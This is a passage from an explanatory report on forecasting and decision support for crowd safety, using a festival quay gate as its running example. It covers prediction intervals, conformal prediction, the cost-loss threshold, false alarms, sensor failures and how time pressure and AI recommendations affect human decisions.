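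Van Geloven and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which actions a model is meant to inform, then predicting the outcome under each. Ordinary forecasting methods can do this only with data from randomised trials. With any other data, developers have to use causal methods and defend the assumptions behind them. No event team will randomise whether to close a gate near its limit, but it could safely randomise something milder, such as which route the signs suggest on a quiet afternoon.

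### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If the model forecasts 5.1 for 20:15 and the crowd manager closes the gate at 20:00, the density will be 3.3. Anyone who later compares the two figures will find an error of 1.8, so a warning that worked will look like a false alarm. Retraining the model on that evening makes the problem worse by adding one more example of a crowded quay that apparently emptied by itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which people's responses to a model change the data for its next version and can make it less accurate. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, a case that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes. For example, a public message that the quay will soon be full might well make people hurry to get in.

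Economists have long argued about whether a forecast can be accurate if people react to it. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern held that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted and so invalidate itself. Three scholars replied that a forecast can still match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. That may be true of a traffic forecast. If a predicted delay of 20 minutes deters so many drivers that there is no delay, and a predicted delay of zero attracts enough of them to cause a jam, some prediction in between should be correct.

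When a crowd manager uses a forecast to decide whether to open or close a gate, it may be impossible for any single number to be right, however good the model is. Suppose the manager closes the gate at 20:00 whenever the forecast density for 20:15 is 5.0 or more. A forecast of 5.1 leads to a closure and a density of 3.3, but a forecast of 3.3 leaves the gate open, and the density reaches 5.1.

The solution is to state the action that each forecast assumes: a density of 5.1 if the gate stays open, and 3.3 if the order to close it goes out now. Afterwards, the team should compare the outcome only with the forecast for the action it took. If the team closes the gate and the density reaches 3.3, the forecast for closure was correct, but the result doesn't show whether the 5.1 forecast was.

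### Simulating the future that didn't happen

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the operator had acted differently, so researchers use simulators, which can run the same situation twice. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Forecasting*, simulated six networks carrying traffic, electricity or water, with and without an action such as holding a traffic light in one phase. A single action noticeably changed only 0.5% to 7.3% of the values to be predicted. In five of the networks, the noticeable effects stayed within two links of the action, but in the sixth, a water network, they reached 20 links away.

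The model first forecasts the network without the action, then adds a separate forecast of the change, which is fixed at zero until the action begins. At places where no action had occurred in training, it had the lowest average error on five of the six networks. The second forecast is also a useful explanation because it shows the action's predicted effect by place and minute. The model's accuracy has been shown only against simulators, so any mistake in how a simulator represents drivers would pass into the model unnoticed.

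General-purpose forecasting models perform worst on actions that an operator has never tried. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested such models, language models and simple regressions on simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. Each method received a history of events and had to forecast the effect of one more. Skill was measured as the improvement over repeating the last known value. When the new event repeated an earlier one, skill ranged from 48% to 85%. When it went beyond anything in the history, skill ranged from −7% to 50%, so the weakest method did worse than assuming that nothing would change. Longer histories helped, and changing several things at once made the task harder. Newer models may do better, but a supplier should still mark any what-if forecast for an action with no precedent in its data.

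*PedNStream* (2026) simulates pedestrian flows across a whole street network quickly enough to test redirection, capacity limits and flow separation repeatedly during an event. Few event teams do this yet, which *Computational decision support for crowd management applications* attributes to the uncertainty of crowd models and the computing power that large sites need. The quay calculation avoids both problems because it is quick and follows from how a gate works, but it can't predict how people will react when they find the gate shut.

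### Lookahead at a traffic signal

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, a tool that looks ahead to explain a program that advises a human operator on traffic lights. The program has learned by trial and error which directions to give a green light. SPOT takes 100 samples of what the program might choose next, simulates the result of each distinct choice and repeats the process from there, three steps deep. It then compares the program's most likely path with the most likely alternative and shows the operator a short paragraph headed TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

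SPOT was tested on one simulated junction. A stationary vehicle blocked a lane for ten minutes just upstream of the sensors, so the signal program's inputs looked normal while an undetected queue grew. Shortly after the blockage began, SPOT gave the label INTERVENE and identified a different signal phase as the better choice. Fifty steps later, it gave the label TRUST. A SHAP attribution for the moment labelled INTERVENE showed which inputs had driven the program's choice but did not indicate a problem.

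This demonstrates well why an operator needs consequences as well as reasons, but it is weak evidence for the tool. Gozlan and Goldman show only two decisions, don't report how often the labels were right, and haven't yet tested them on operators. Each step lasts five seconds, so the tree covers about 15 seconds, and few people could read and act on a new paragraph every five seconds. The simulated futures also apparently included the stationary vehicle, which a real control room's simulator would include only if somebody had reported it. The tree contains only actions that the program might choose, so it has no branch for other actions an operator might think of.

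### The bowtie at Scheveningen

The Crowd Safety Manager, which the police and the city of The Hague use at Scheveningen, covers risk more broadly by using a bowtie diagram. The diagram shows the event to be avoided in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with the measures that could interrupt each path. For the quay, the event in the middle would be "density passes 5.0". The ferry and the slow exit would be on the left, along with closing the gate to prevent the event. Falls and crushing would be on the right, along with clear access for medics to limit the harm.

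MICD's 2023 paper on the system combines forecasts of crowding with "aggravating factors", such as the weather, the mood and people's reasons for coming, to estimate the risk of an incident. This suits operators, because a density of 4.4 people per square metre poses a different problem at an angry demonstration than at a family fair. However, the paper concentrates on the left side of the diagram, and its results concern forecasts of visitor numbers several days ahead. The paper describes these forecasts as accurate enough, though some locations may need more data. The results don't show what a measure will achieve.

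According to MICD, the system's inputs include the crowd measures that staff have planned or already taken. These inputs help to forecast an evening that follows the plan, but they don't by themselves show what would happen without the measures, for the same reason that the heart-disease model can't be used to advise anyone to stop their tablets.

Cities have used the system at several events, including King's Day and the marathon in Rotterdam in 2023. MICD reports that the forecasts were reliable but gives no figures for decisions they improved. The Municipality of The Hague's *Crowd Measurements* describes the aims of a further one-year pilot, begun in 2025, but gives no results. A successor project, AI-COMPASS, runs until 2029 and aims to produce real what-if forecasts. It is meant to give authorities an outlook for the next hour, then the likely impact of different decisions, and leave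 the choice to them.

### Lanes and officers at a border

*Multi-Horizon Explainable Queue Forecasting and Resource-Aware Decision Support for Intelligent Border Control* (Mama, Christidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts queues at a border crossing 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead, then recommends changes to lanes and staffing. Each recommendation includes the lanes and queues affected, the expected impact, the constraints the software has checked, an explanation, and whether a person must approve it. The constraints include the number of officers available and whether a lane has the equipment to inspect trucks.

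The list of constraints is worth copying. A recommendation to open a lane is useless if no officer is free to staff it, and operators who can see that the software has checked for this don't have to check it themselves.

The estimate of expected impact is weakly supported. Mama and colleagues trained the system on 28 days of artificial data and tested it on seven more. Its waiting-time forecasts were off by an average of 5.0 minutes at 15 minutes ahead and 8.5 minutes at two hours ahead. Those errors are for predicting the queue, and nobody has measured how accurately the system predicts the effect of opening a lane. Mama and colleagues write that the impact estimates need checking in a simulator or at a real border before anyone relies on them. Until then, a screen should show the direction of the effect and leave out the minutes saved.

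### One recommendation, or evidence for several options?

The border system recommends an action and gives reasons for it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues against this design. Miller writes that people who see a recommendation tend to fix on it, and that the explanation only justifies the recommendation. He proposes that the system give evidence for and against each option the person is considering, without choosing one.

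The strongest support comes from a study of professional pilots. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 of them in a flight simulator with a tool for choosing an alternative airport. In one scenario, Hamburg airport had closed and the tool's first recommendation was Hanover, which is nearby and normally a sensible choice. But every other flight to Hamburg also had to divert, and Hanover was filling up. The tool did not account for the diverted flights, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in its table.

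| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|
| A table of airports, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations in the emergency | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints about each airport, no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Hints during normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The only statistically significant difference was between pilots given recommendations and pilots given no AI, and its size is very uncertain because each group had eight pilots. Giving pilots hints without a recommendation also caused problems. The hints marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots avoided those airports even though they knew the runways were fine.

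A larger experiment also seems to favour Miller. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. People given a recommendation followed the model in 73.9% of the cases where it was wrong. Those given evidence for all three prices and no recommendation gave the same wrong answer as the model in 53.3% of such cases, but they also departed from correct predictions more often, in 24.4% of cases against 17.8%. The two groups took about the same time.

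However, the researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong half the time. If the same percentages held for a model that was wrong one time in ten, recommendations would lead to fewer of these two kinds of mistake than evidence alone (about 23% of cases versus 27%). The two designs would lead to equally many mistakes if the model were wrong about a quarter of the time. This comparison counts every mistake equally, which a crowd manager would not. Evidence can also mislead people. For one house it pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw it and explained their choice had followed it.

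Another objection is that weighing evidence is harder work and people may prefer a simple recommendation, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) concedes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a word-puzzle experiment with 290 people in which those given a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision and those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5, with no difference in accuracy. Miller recommends his approach for infrequent decisions with time to explore the options, which rules out many control-room decisions.

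Benk and Miller did find that recommendations made people readier to answer "yes" on weak evidence, and that people who knew more about the subject were affected just as much. The safety plan should state how much evidence justifies closing a gate, and the screen's layout shouldn't change that threshold by accident.

The quay has only three options worth showing: close now, close in a few minutes, or leave the gate open. The crowd manager can compare them in a small table like the one above, so reviewing the evidence for each takes little time. The table should be on the screen all evening, since the pilots who had hints before the emergency could prepare a plan. In a medical emergency, pilots who got early hints and then a recommendation decided about 80 seconds faster than those who got only the recommendation. The screen can also show a recommendation if the safety plan already prescribes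 the action. With or without one, it should list what the forecasts leave out. Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the tool had taken into account, while only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport.

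## Saying how certain a forecast is and when to act on it

The crowd manager's table gives a single density for each option, but the true density will rarely match it exactly. Suppose the forecast of 4.4 people per square metre for 20:10 has a standard error of 0.6, which is roughly the typical size of its errors. The quay then has about a one in six chance of passing the limit of 5.0, but a crowd manager who sees only the 4.4 will probably leave the gate open because it is below the limit. Whether that chance is high enough to close the gate depends on the problems a closure would cause and those it would prevent.

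### Prediction intervals and calibration

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true outcome with a stated frequency. If the forecast's errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 80% of them are smaller than 1.28 standard errors. The 80% interval for the quay is therefore

4.4 ± 1.28 × 0.6, or 3.6 to 5.2.

The limit of 5.0 is one standard error above the forecast, so under a normal distribution the chance of passing it is 16%. From the interval alone, the crowd manager can tell only that the chance is more than 10%, because the interval leaves a 10% chance above 5.2. The screen should show the probability as well as the range.

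Both figures are useful only if they are calibrated, which means that events with a stated chance of 16% happen about 16 times in 100. One evening can't show whether they are, since the quay could pass 5.0 even after a sound forecast of 16%. Checking calibration means grouping many forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how often the event happened. In a psychology dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) compared frost forecasts with outcomes in this way. On days with a stated chance of 10% to 16%, the temperature fell to freezing about 11% of the time.

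A calibrated forecast can still be useless. If the quay is dangerous in 1% of periods, a screen that always shows "1%" is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide. Raeth and Ludwig (2025) argue in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* that forecasts should be judged by how much they improve decisions. If a crowd manager closes the gate at 5%, showing 3% when the risk is 8%, or the reverse, leads to the wrong decision, but mixing up 50% and 60% doesn't matter because the gate closes either way.

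### Conformal prediction

Crowd errors often don't follow a bell curve, because a ferry can push the count far above the forecast and nothing pushes it equally far below. Conformal prediction avoids the problem by taking the width of the interval directly from the model's past errors. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the past data and set the rest aside.
2. Forecast the periods set aside and record the size of each error.
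3. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest and, for an 80% interval, take the one in position 0.8 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that error to each new forecast for the upper end, and subtract it for the lower end.

With 99 past errors, the position is 80. If the 80th smallest error is 0.77 people per square metre, the interval for the quay is again 3.6 to 5.2. The crowd manager can also use the same records to estimate the chance of passing 5.0 without assuming a bell curve. If the true density exceeded the forecast by more than 0.6 in 16% of those periods, that chance is about 16%.

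The method works because a new error from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the 80 smallest. This holds even for a poor model, though its interval will be wide. Very high certainty requires a lot of data, with at least 99 past errors for a 99% interval and at least 999 for a 99.9% interval.

The simple version gives every forecast interval the same width, whether it covers a quiet morning or the hour before the fireworks. Conformalized quantile regression starts with lower and upper bounds that the model adapts to the conditions, then shifts both by an amount calculated from past errors. *Probabilistic time-series crowd forecasting at Hague Beach, the Netherlands* (Hari, Daamen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on hourly forecasts up to 14 days ahead. The adaptive method came close to its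 stated coverage with narrower intervals than the simple one. Daamen and colleagues used it for the 90% intervals in their live system at SAIL 2025.

Both versions assume that the new period is similar enough to the old ones that shuffling it in among them would make no difference. A rare emergency breaks this assumption. If a fire alarm empties a nearby hall onto the quay, the resulting error isn't comparable with the past errors in the ranking, and the 80% figure no longer applies.

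Even on normal evenings, the 80% is an average over all periods. An interval that holds 83% of the time in the quietest nine-tenths of periods and 53% of the time in the busiest tenth still averages 80%. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate coverage figure for the most crowded hours. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that conformal prediction needs care when the person using the forecast has information that the model lacks. For example, a crowd manager who has just heard on the radio about a second ferry should treat the upper end of the interval as too low.

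### How accuracy changed with the horizon at SAIL 2025

Two studies of the Amsterdam festival give figures for different forecast horizons. Li and colleagues tested 80% intervals for forecasts up to an hour ahead, between 08:00 and 22:00. Their best version of Chronos-2, Amazon's pre-trained model, used all the festival data so far plus the date and hour. The next 90-second count fell inside its interval 77% to 83% of the time, depending on the sensor and direction, close to the stated 80%.

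All 40 counts in the hour stayed inside their intervals in only 39% to 69% of forecasts. On average, the counts stayed inside for the first 30 to 45 minutes. If misses were independent, almost no forecast would have kept all 40 counts inside. Misses therefore come in runs, and a forecast that has just missed should be trusted less.

These averages did not hold in a surge, when a crowd manager would have needed the intervals most. On the last afternoon, a sensor whose daily peaks had been around 40 people per 90 seconds reached 148. Between 14:00 and 16:00, the 80% intervals of the six model versions were overconfident, containing the next count only 60% to 74% of the time, and the average time before the first miss fell to between 18 and 26 minutes.

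*How Good Are Time-Series Foundation Models for Pedestrian Crowd Count Forecasting?* covers forecasts from two hours to a day ahead. The table gives average errors on the final day at a busy sensor, which counted an average of 103 people every three minutes over the festival.

| Method | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the previous day | 85.2 | 74.6 | 65.4 | 89.3 |
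| LightGBM (decision trees) | 35.6 | 69.3 | 62.2 | 123.3 |
| N-HiTS (deep learning) | 38.3 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 109.5 |
| TimesFM (Google, pre-trained) | 51.5 | 102.3 | 138.3 | 122.5 |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon, pre-trained) | 49.7 | 115.6 | 167.3 | 174.8 |

The decision trees' error roughly doubled between the two-hour and six-hour forecasts, and at 24 hours it was larger than the sensor's average count. Copying the previous day's counts, which requires no training, beat every other method at 24 hours. In this test, the pre-trained models received only the last six hours of counts, which probably made their long-range forecasts worse.

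Part of the pattern is unrelated to the horizon. The first row, which uses yesterday's count as the forecast, varies between 65 and 89, even though that count is an equally good guide to 20:00 today whether someone looks it up two or 12 hours in advance. The tests at different horizons must have covered different hours of the day, some harder to predict.

At a sensor with medium traffic, the best method's error also grew with the forecast horizon, from 14.9 at two hours to 40.6 at 24 hours. A supplier who quotes a single accuracy figure should have to state the horizon. These results do not include the error of a ten-minute density forecast, so a festival has to measure that on its own site.

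### The cost-loss rule

Every winter, road authorities face the same problem as at the quay. *Decision Guidance with Probabilistic Road Forecasts*, a Met Office presentation (Odbert and Shapland, 2018), gives the example of a road with a forecast surface temperature of 1.5°C. This central forecast is above freezing, but ice is still possible, so the road authority has to decide whether to treat the road.

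Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would prevent and *p* the probability of that loss if nobody acts. Acting costs *C* whether or not the harm was coming. Not acting costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when *C* < *p* × *L*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose for now that passing 5.0 on the quay means a crush, and that a crush is 20 times as bad as a needless closure. The action threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. The chance of passing 5.0 is 16%, which is above the threshold, so the gate should close even though the central forecast is below the limit. Over 100 such evenings, closing the gate every time would mean 100 closures, while leaving it open would lead to 16 crushes, which would be as bad as 320 closures.

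The threshold can also be expressed as a density, which may be easier to use in a briefing.

| Crush compared with a closure | Action threshold | Close when the central forecast reaches | At a forecast of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as costly | 20% | 4.5 | Leave open |
| 20 times | 5% | 4.0 | Close |
| 100 times | 1% | 3.6 | Close |

These densities apply only when the standard error is 0.6. If a better model halved the standard error to 0.3, a forecast of 4.4 would mean a 2.3% chance of passing 5.0. At a threshold of 5%, the gate could then stay open, whereas the same forecast with a standard error of 0.6 would mean closing it.

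Closing the gate reduces the danger without removing it, which the simple rule does not account for. If the order goes out at 20:00, the forecast for 20:10 falls to 3.6, which still leaves a 1% chance of passing 5.0 if the standard error stays the same. The reduction, 15 percentage points, is therefore the figure to compare with the threshold. Closing can also create danger elsewhere. If the queue outside has a 12% chance of causing an equally bad crush, the net reduction is only 3 points, and closing is no longer justified.

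A crowd can also pass 5.0 without a crush, as the Pamplona crowd shows. If a crush follows one time in 100, the chance of a crush on the quay is 0.16%, and the ratio would have to be above about 600, rather than 20, to justify closing the gate. A crush that kills people is surely that much worse than a shut gate, so the decision stays the same. But the safety plan has to use the same event for the probability and the loss.

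Finally, the rule allows only two choices, acting now or not acting at all. The crowd manager could also use part of the time budget to wait for the next forecast, which makes sense if new counts might change the decision.

### Who may set the ratio

The data do not determine that a crush is 20 times as bad as a closure. In some fields, the person deciding can choose this ratio freely. *Bridging the gap between ensemble forecasting and end-user needs* describes a Météo-France prototype that weighs costs and losses for vineyards at risk from spring frost. The grower can choose the ratio because the grower both pays for the protection and bears the loss if frost destroys the grapes. At a festival, the organiser loses trade if the gate closes, but visitors suffer if it stays open and there is a crush, so an organiser who sets the ratio alone has a reason to set it too low.

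The supplier shouldn't set the threshold either, but often does so without noticing. If a screen turns red when the central forecast reaches 5.0, it does so at a 50% probability of reaching that level, which implies that a crush is only twice as bad as a needless closure, a ratio few people would accept.

The crowd manager is also a poor choice, since they would be weighing lives against angry visitors in the middle of the evening. The best choice is whoever is legally accountable for public safety, which in Seoul's Yongsan district would be the head of the local government. That person should consult the organiser, the police and the medical team, then set the ratio before the event and write it into the safety plan.

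Every rule for closing the gate implies a ratio between how bad a crossing is and how bad a closure is, although some people will object to putting a value on a life. People can argue about that ratio only if it is stated, and they don't need to agree on the exact number. If closing the gate cuts the chance of a crossing by 15 percentage points, anyone who thinks a crossing is more than about seven times as bad as a closure would close it, so ratios of 20 and 1,000 lead to the same decision that evening.

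### Whether people decide better with probabilities

LeClerc's dissertation reports a series of road-salting experiments, which are also the subject of *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012). Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so the best strategy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. All the students saw a temperature forecast, and some groups also saw the chance of freezing or advice from a computer that followed the 17% rule.

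| What participants saw | Average loss per night compared with the best strategy |
|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 |
| Temperature and a percentage | $223 |
| Temperature and the number of "days like this" out of 100 | $205 |

Both kinds of probability led to significantly better decisions than the temperature alone. The table covers only the participants who began with the more accurate forecasts, about half of the 284 in the analysis. Among those who began with poor forecasts, the format made no significant difference, which suggests that poor forecasts on the first evening could remove much of the benefit of showing probabilities.

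Probabilities helped least just above the threshold. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Participants who reported using a cut-off put it at about 30% on average, and only two of the 155 who saw probabilities described anything like comparing the cost with the loss. This is worrying for the quay, where the threshold is 5% and a 16% chance may look reassuringly small.

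Explaining the arithmetic behind the computer's advice didn't significantly improve decisions. Combining the advice with a probability did, lowering the average expected cost from $1,121 a night to between $1,034 and $1,054. LeClerc concludes that the combination preserves the strengths of both, including more caution at low probabilities, but the figures don't support the claim about caution. Participants given both still failed to salt just above the threshold in 51% to 60% of cases, about the same as the 55% for those who saw only the temperature.

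The safety plan should therefore prescribe what happens at the threshold, and the screen should show that threshold beside the probability ("16%; plan: close at 5%"). A crowd manager may still overrule the plan for a good reason, but shouldn't have to decide each time whether 16% is high enough to act on.

Other evidence also favours showing probabilities. The Winton Centre's *Information about certainty of a weather forecast helped decision making* describes an online Met Office game about selling ice cream, in which players who saw the chance of rain scored better on average. Dunham, Krocak and Prestley (2025), in *Tornado Watch Probabilities in Practice*, a study of emergency managers, write that two decades of research have found that people trust forecasts more and understand them better when probabilities are included. *Decisions With Uncertainty*, a review, points out that this research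 compares people who have probabilities with people who don't, whereas older, more pessimistic studies compared people with a rational standard. Both comparisons are fair, and the salting experiments show that people can decide better with probabilities than without them and still fall well short of the rational standard.

Newer experiments replace the plain number or add to it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) tests probabilities that the researchers calibrated and then altered to correct for how people misjudge risk. Participants used them to decide about cancelling outdoor plans and approving loans. Altered numbers would be a bad idea in a control room, where several services compare the same figure with a written threshold. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) adds a statement of experts' confidence to a forecast with an interval, before people decide whether to switch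 off an electrical circuit. It cites earlier evidence that combining the two can make people more cautious, which might help at low probabilities.

Students who made 120 decisions and learned the outcome of each had far more practice than a crowd manager gets. A manager who sees one dangerous evening in ten years can't learn from experience how often a 5% risk comes true.

### False alarms and alarm fatigue

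A low threshold means many false alarms, and so does a rare danger, even with a good detector. Suppose that danger occurs in 1% of ten-minute periods, and that a detector catches 90% of the dangerous periods but also goes off in 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 periods:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

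Of the 585 alerts, 90 are right, or about 15%. A supplier can truthfully advertise "90% detection" for a system whose alerts are wrong about five times in six. Buyers should ask what share of alerts will be right at their own site, which depends on how often danger occurs there. If danger occurred in 10% of periods, two-thirds of the same detector's alerts would be right.

This detector's alerts are worth acting on even though most are false alarms. The chance of danger is 15% after an alert, three times the 5% threshold for acting, and 0.1% without one. The alerts only help if operators keep responding to them despite the false alarms.

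People may not keep acting on alarms that are usually unnecessary. This detector would go off about twice in a six-hour evening, nearly always needlessly. LeClerc's review of earlier studies notes that people respond more slowly to alarms with a poor record, but it also finds that most people who evacuate unnecessarily before a hurricane would evacuate again. In the first salting experiment, almost 60% of the computer's recommendations to salt proved unnecessary, and participants followed the advice for three nights on average before abandoning it.

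The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold for an alert. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this idea in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* by varying the threshold behind the computer's advice. With a penalty of $5,000, the best threshold was 20%. The dissertation reports the test in detail.

| Computer advised salt at | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 |
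|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to people's decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice, although the computer missed six freezing nights instead of two. Keeping the threshold at 20% and showing the chance of freezing worked better. It lowered the average expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991, and participants followed the advice more often. False alarms did some harm, since people did worst with the 10% threshold.

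An event team can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Looking at a camera takes almost no effort, so it is justified at a much lower probability than closing a gate. If a first alert leads only to a check, and the check rules out four-fifths of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones, 46% of the remaining alerts are right. During the check, the team has to look for signs of what is coming, such as a docking ferry or a blocked exit.

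### When sensors fail or conditions are unfamiliar

All the probabilities so far depend on working sensors. Suppose the counter at the quay's gate stops at 20:00 and the software fills the gap with zeros. The simple sum then starts with 3,000 people, adds no arrivals and subtracts 600 departures, which leaves 2,400 people at 20:10. The screen shows a density of 2.4 and practically no chance of passing 5.0, even though 200 people a minute are still walking in.

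Some models react sensibly to missing data. Li and colleagues examined a two-hour period at SAIL in which about 30% of one sensor's readings were missing and appeared as zeros. One version of Chronos-2 widened its intervals sharply when the gaps began, which the researchers call "fail-safe" behaviour. Wider intervals do push the decision in the safe direction. On the quay, doubling the standard error to 1.2 raises the chance of passing 5.0 from 16% to 31%. But the crowd manager would see the risk nearly double without knowing that a broken counter was the cause, and might close a gate when the right response is to send someone to count.

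Unfamiliar conditions are harder to detect because every sensor may be working. *Evaluating Crowd Flow Forecasting Algorithms for Indoor Pedestrian Spaces* tested a range of models on simulated crowds and found that all the data-driven ones performed poorly in scenarios that were not in their training data. A model can still produce a narrow interval in such a scenario, so a separate check has to provide the warning.

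| Condition | How the software can detect it | What the crowd manager should see |
|---|---|---|
| A counter has stopped or frozen | No new reading, or the same reading repeated while nearby counters change | The counter's name, the time of its last valid reading, and no probability |
| Some readings are missing | Gaps in the recent data | A wider interval and the reason for it |
| The evening is unlike the training data | Inputs, or combinations of inputs, far from any past period | "Busier than any evening in the data", and no probability |
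| The forecast has started to miss | Three true values in a row outside the 80% interval | Recent forecasts beside the densities that followed |
| The model doesn't use a known event | A comparison of the programme with the model's inputs | "Fireworks not included in this forecast" |

The check for unusual evenings has to cover combinations of inputs because each input can look normal on its own. Rain and a full quay are both common, but a full quay in heavy rain may be new. Three misses in a row would happen less than once in 100 times if misses were independent. They weren't independent at SAIL, so the warning for three misses in a row will appear more often than that. A run of misses is still a good reason to distrust the next forecast, whatever its cause.

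Removing the probability is better than showing one with a caveat, because people may compare any number on the screen with the threshold. However, a blank space can look like an all-clear. The safety plan needs a fallback for this case, such as a steward counting arrivals at the gate and a lower density limit until the forecast returns. A tender could put it like this:

"If a counter that feeds the forecast sends no valid reading for three minutes, the screen shall show the counter's name and the time of its last valid reading, and replace the probability with the fallback measure in the safety plan. The software shall never treat a missing reading as zero."

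These warnings can cause alarm fatigue too. Every festival evening is unusual in some way, and the team will soon ignore a notice that appears all night. Before the event, the supplier should run the checks on past evenings and count how often each warning would have appeared. If "unlike the training data" appears on half of those evenings, the team should loosen the check or, if the evenings really were that different, stop relying on the model's probabilities.

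## Giving an explanation when time is short

The crowd manager has to read the screen while also attending to a radio, a row of cameras and a gate full of people. At 20:00 the manager has 8.3 minutes, and spends about four of them checking the count and agreeing the closure with the police. How much an explanation can add in the remaining time depends on how people make decisions in a hurry.

### How experienced commanders decide

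For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had attended. The researchers picked out 156 moments when a commander could have chosen between at least two actions. The commanders made 78% of these decisions in under a minute, and compared options side by side in fewer than 12%. They recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type in more than 80% of cases.

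The researchers called this a recognition-primed decision. A commander who recognises a situation knows what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and which action to try first. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action, and adjusts it or moves on to another if it seems likely to fail. In a later summary, *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, Gary Klein says the most critical claim is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first.

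One commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a motorway sign. He imagined using a harness, then a rescue strap, but rejected both because they fasten at the front and she was face down. He chose a firefighter's ladder belt instead. The whole decision took less than a minute. The belt was too big and she slipped out of it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a rope would have worked.

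Expectations can matter more than the choice of action. Another officer sprayed water on what looked like the center of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house was unusually hot and quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out. The real fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute.

An explanation for someone who decides like this should therefore describe the situation in familiar terms, give one action and its likely result, and point out anything that doesn't fit. "A ferry is in and the exit is slow" describes the situation far better than a list of contributions. The table comparing three options for the gate is useful earlier in the evening, when the crowd manager has time to study it.

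Klein's team relied on people's memories and did not judge whether the decisions were right, but the pattern also appears in recordings. Cohen-Hatton and Honey's *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue* cites helmet-camera footage from 33 British incidents. In that footage, commanders more often went straight from assessing the situation to acting than stopped to form a plan.

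A bigger difficulty for crowd managers is that recognition depends on experience. One of the American incidents was a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, unlike anything the local commanders had seen. They compared options or invented new ones in 12 of 22 decisions there, against 17 of 134 in the other incidents. A crowd manager may have handled hundreds of busy evenings without ever seeing a crush. Rehearsals have to provide that experience, and the alert has to make sense to someone who has never seen one.

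### What time pressure does to people who have advice

Automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Most experiments measure only the first kind of error.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave members of the public logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20%. It gave a short reason for each recommendation. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could then change their answer. Two countdowns created time pressure, one for the whole session and one of 60 seconds for each puzzle.

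In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without the countdowns. They finished faster when advice was shown first than when it was shown after they had given an initial answer, both with the countdowns (39 seconds against 56) and without them (48 against 65). Over-reliance on advice shown first did not rise significantly under time pressure. However, people who had already worked with the countdowns kept hurrying after they were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore assigned each of 316 new participants to only one condition.

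| Second experiment | Time per puzzle | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Followed inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, no advice | 86 s | 0.66 | – |
| No countdown, advice first | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| No countdown, advice after an answer | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
| Countdown, no advice | 44 s | 0.51 | – |
| Countdown, advice first | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
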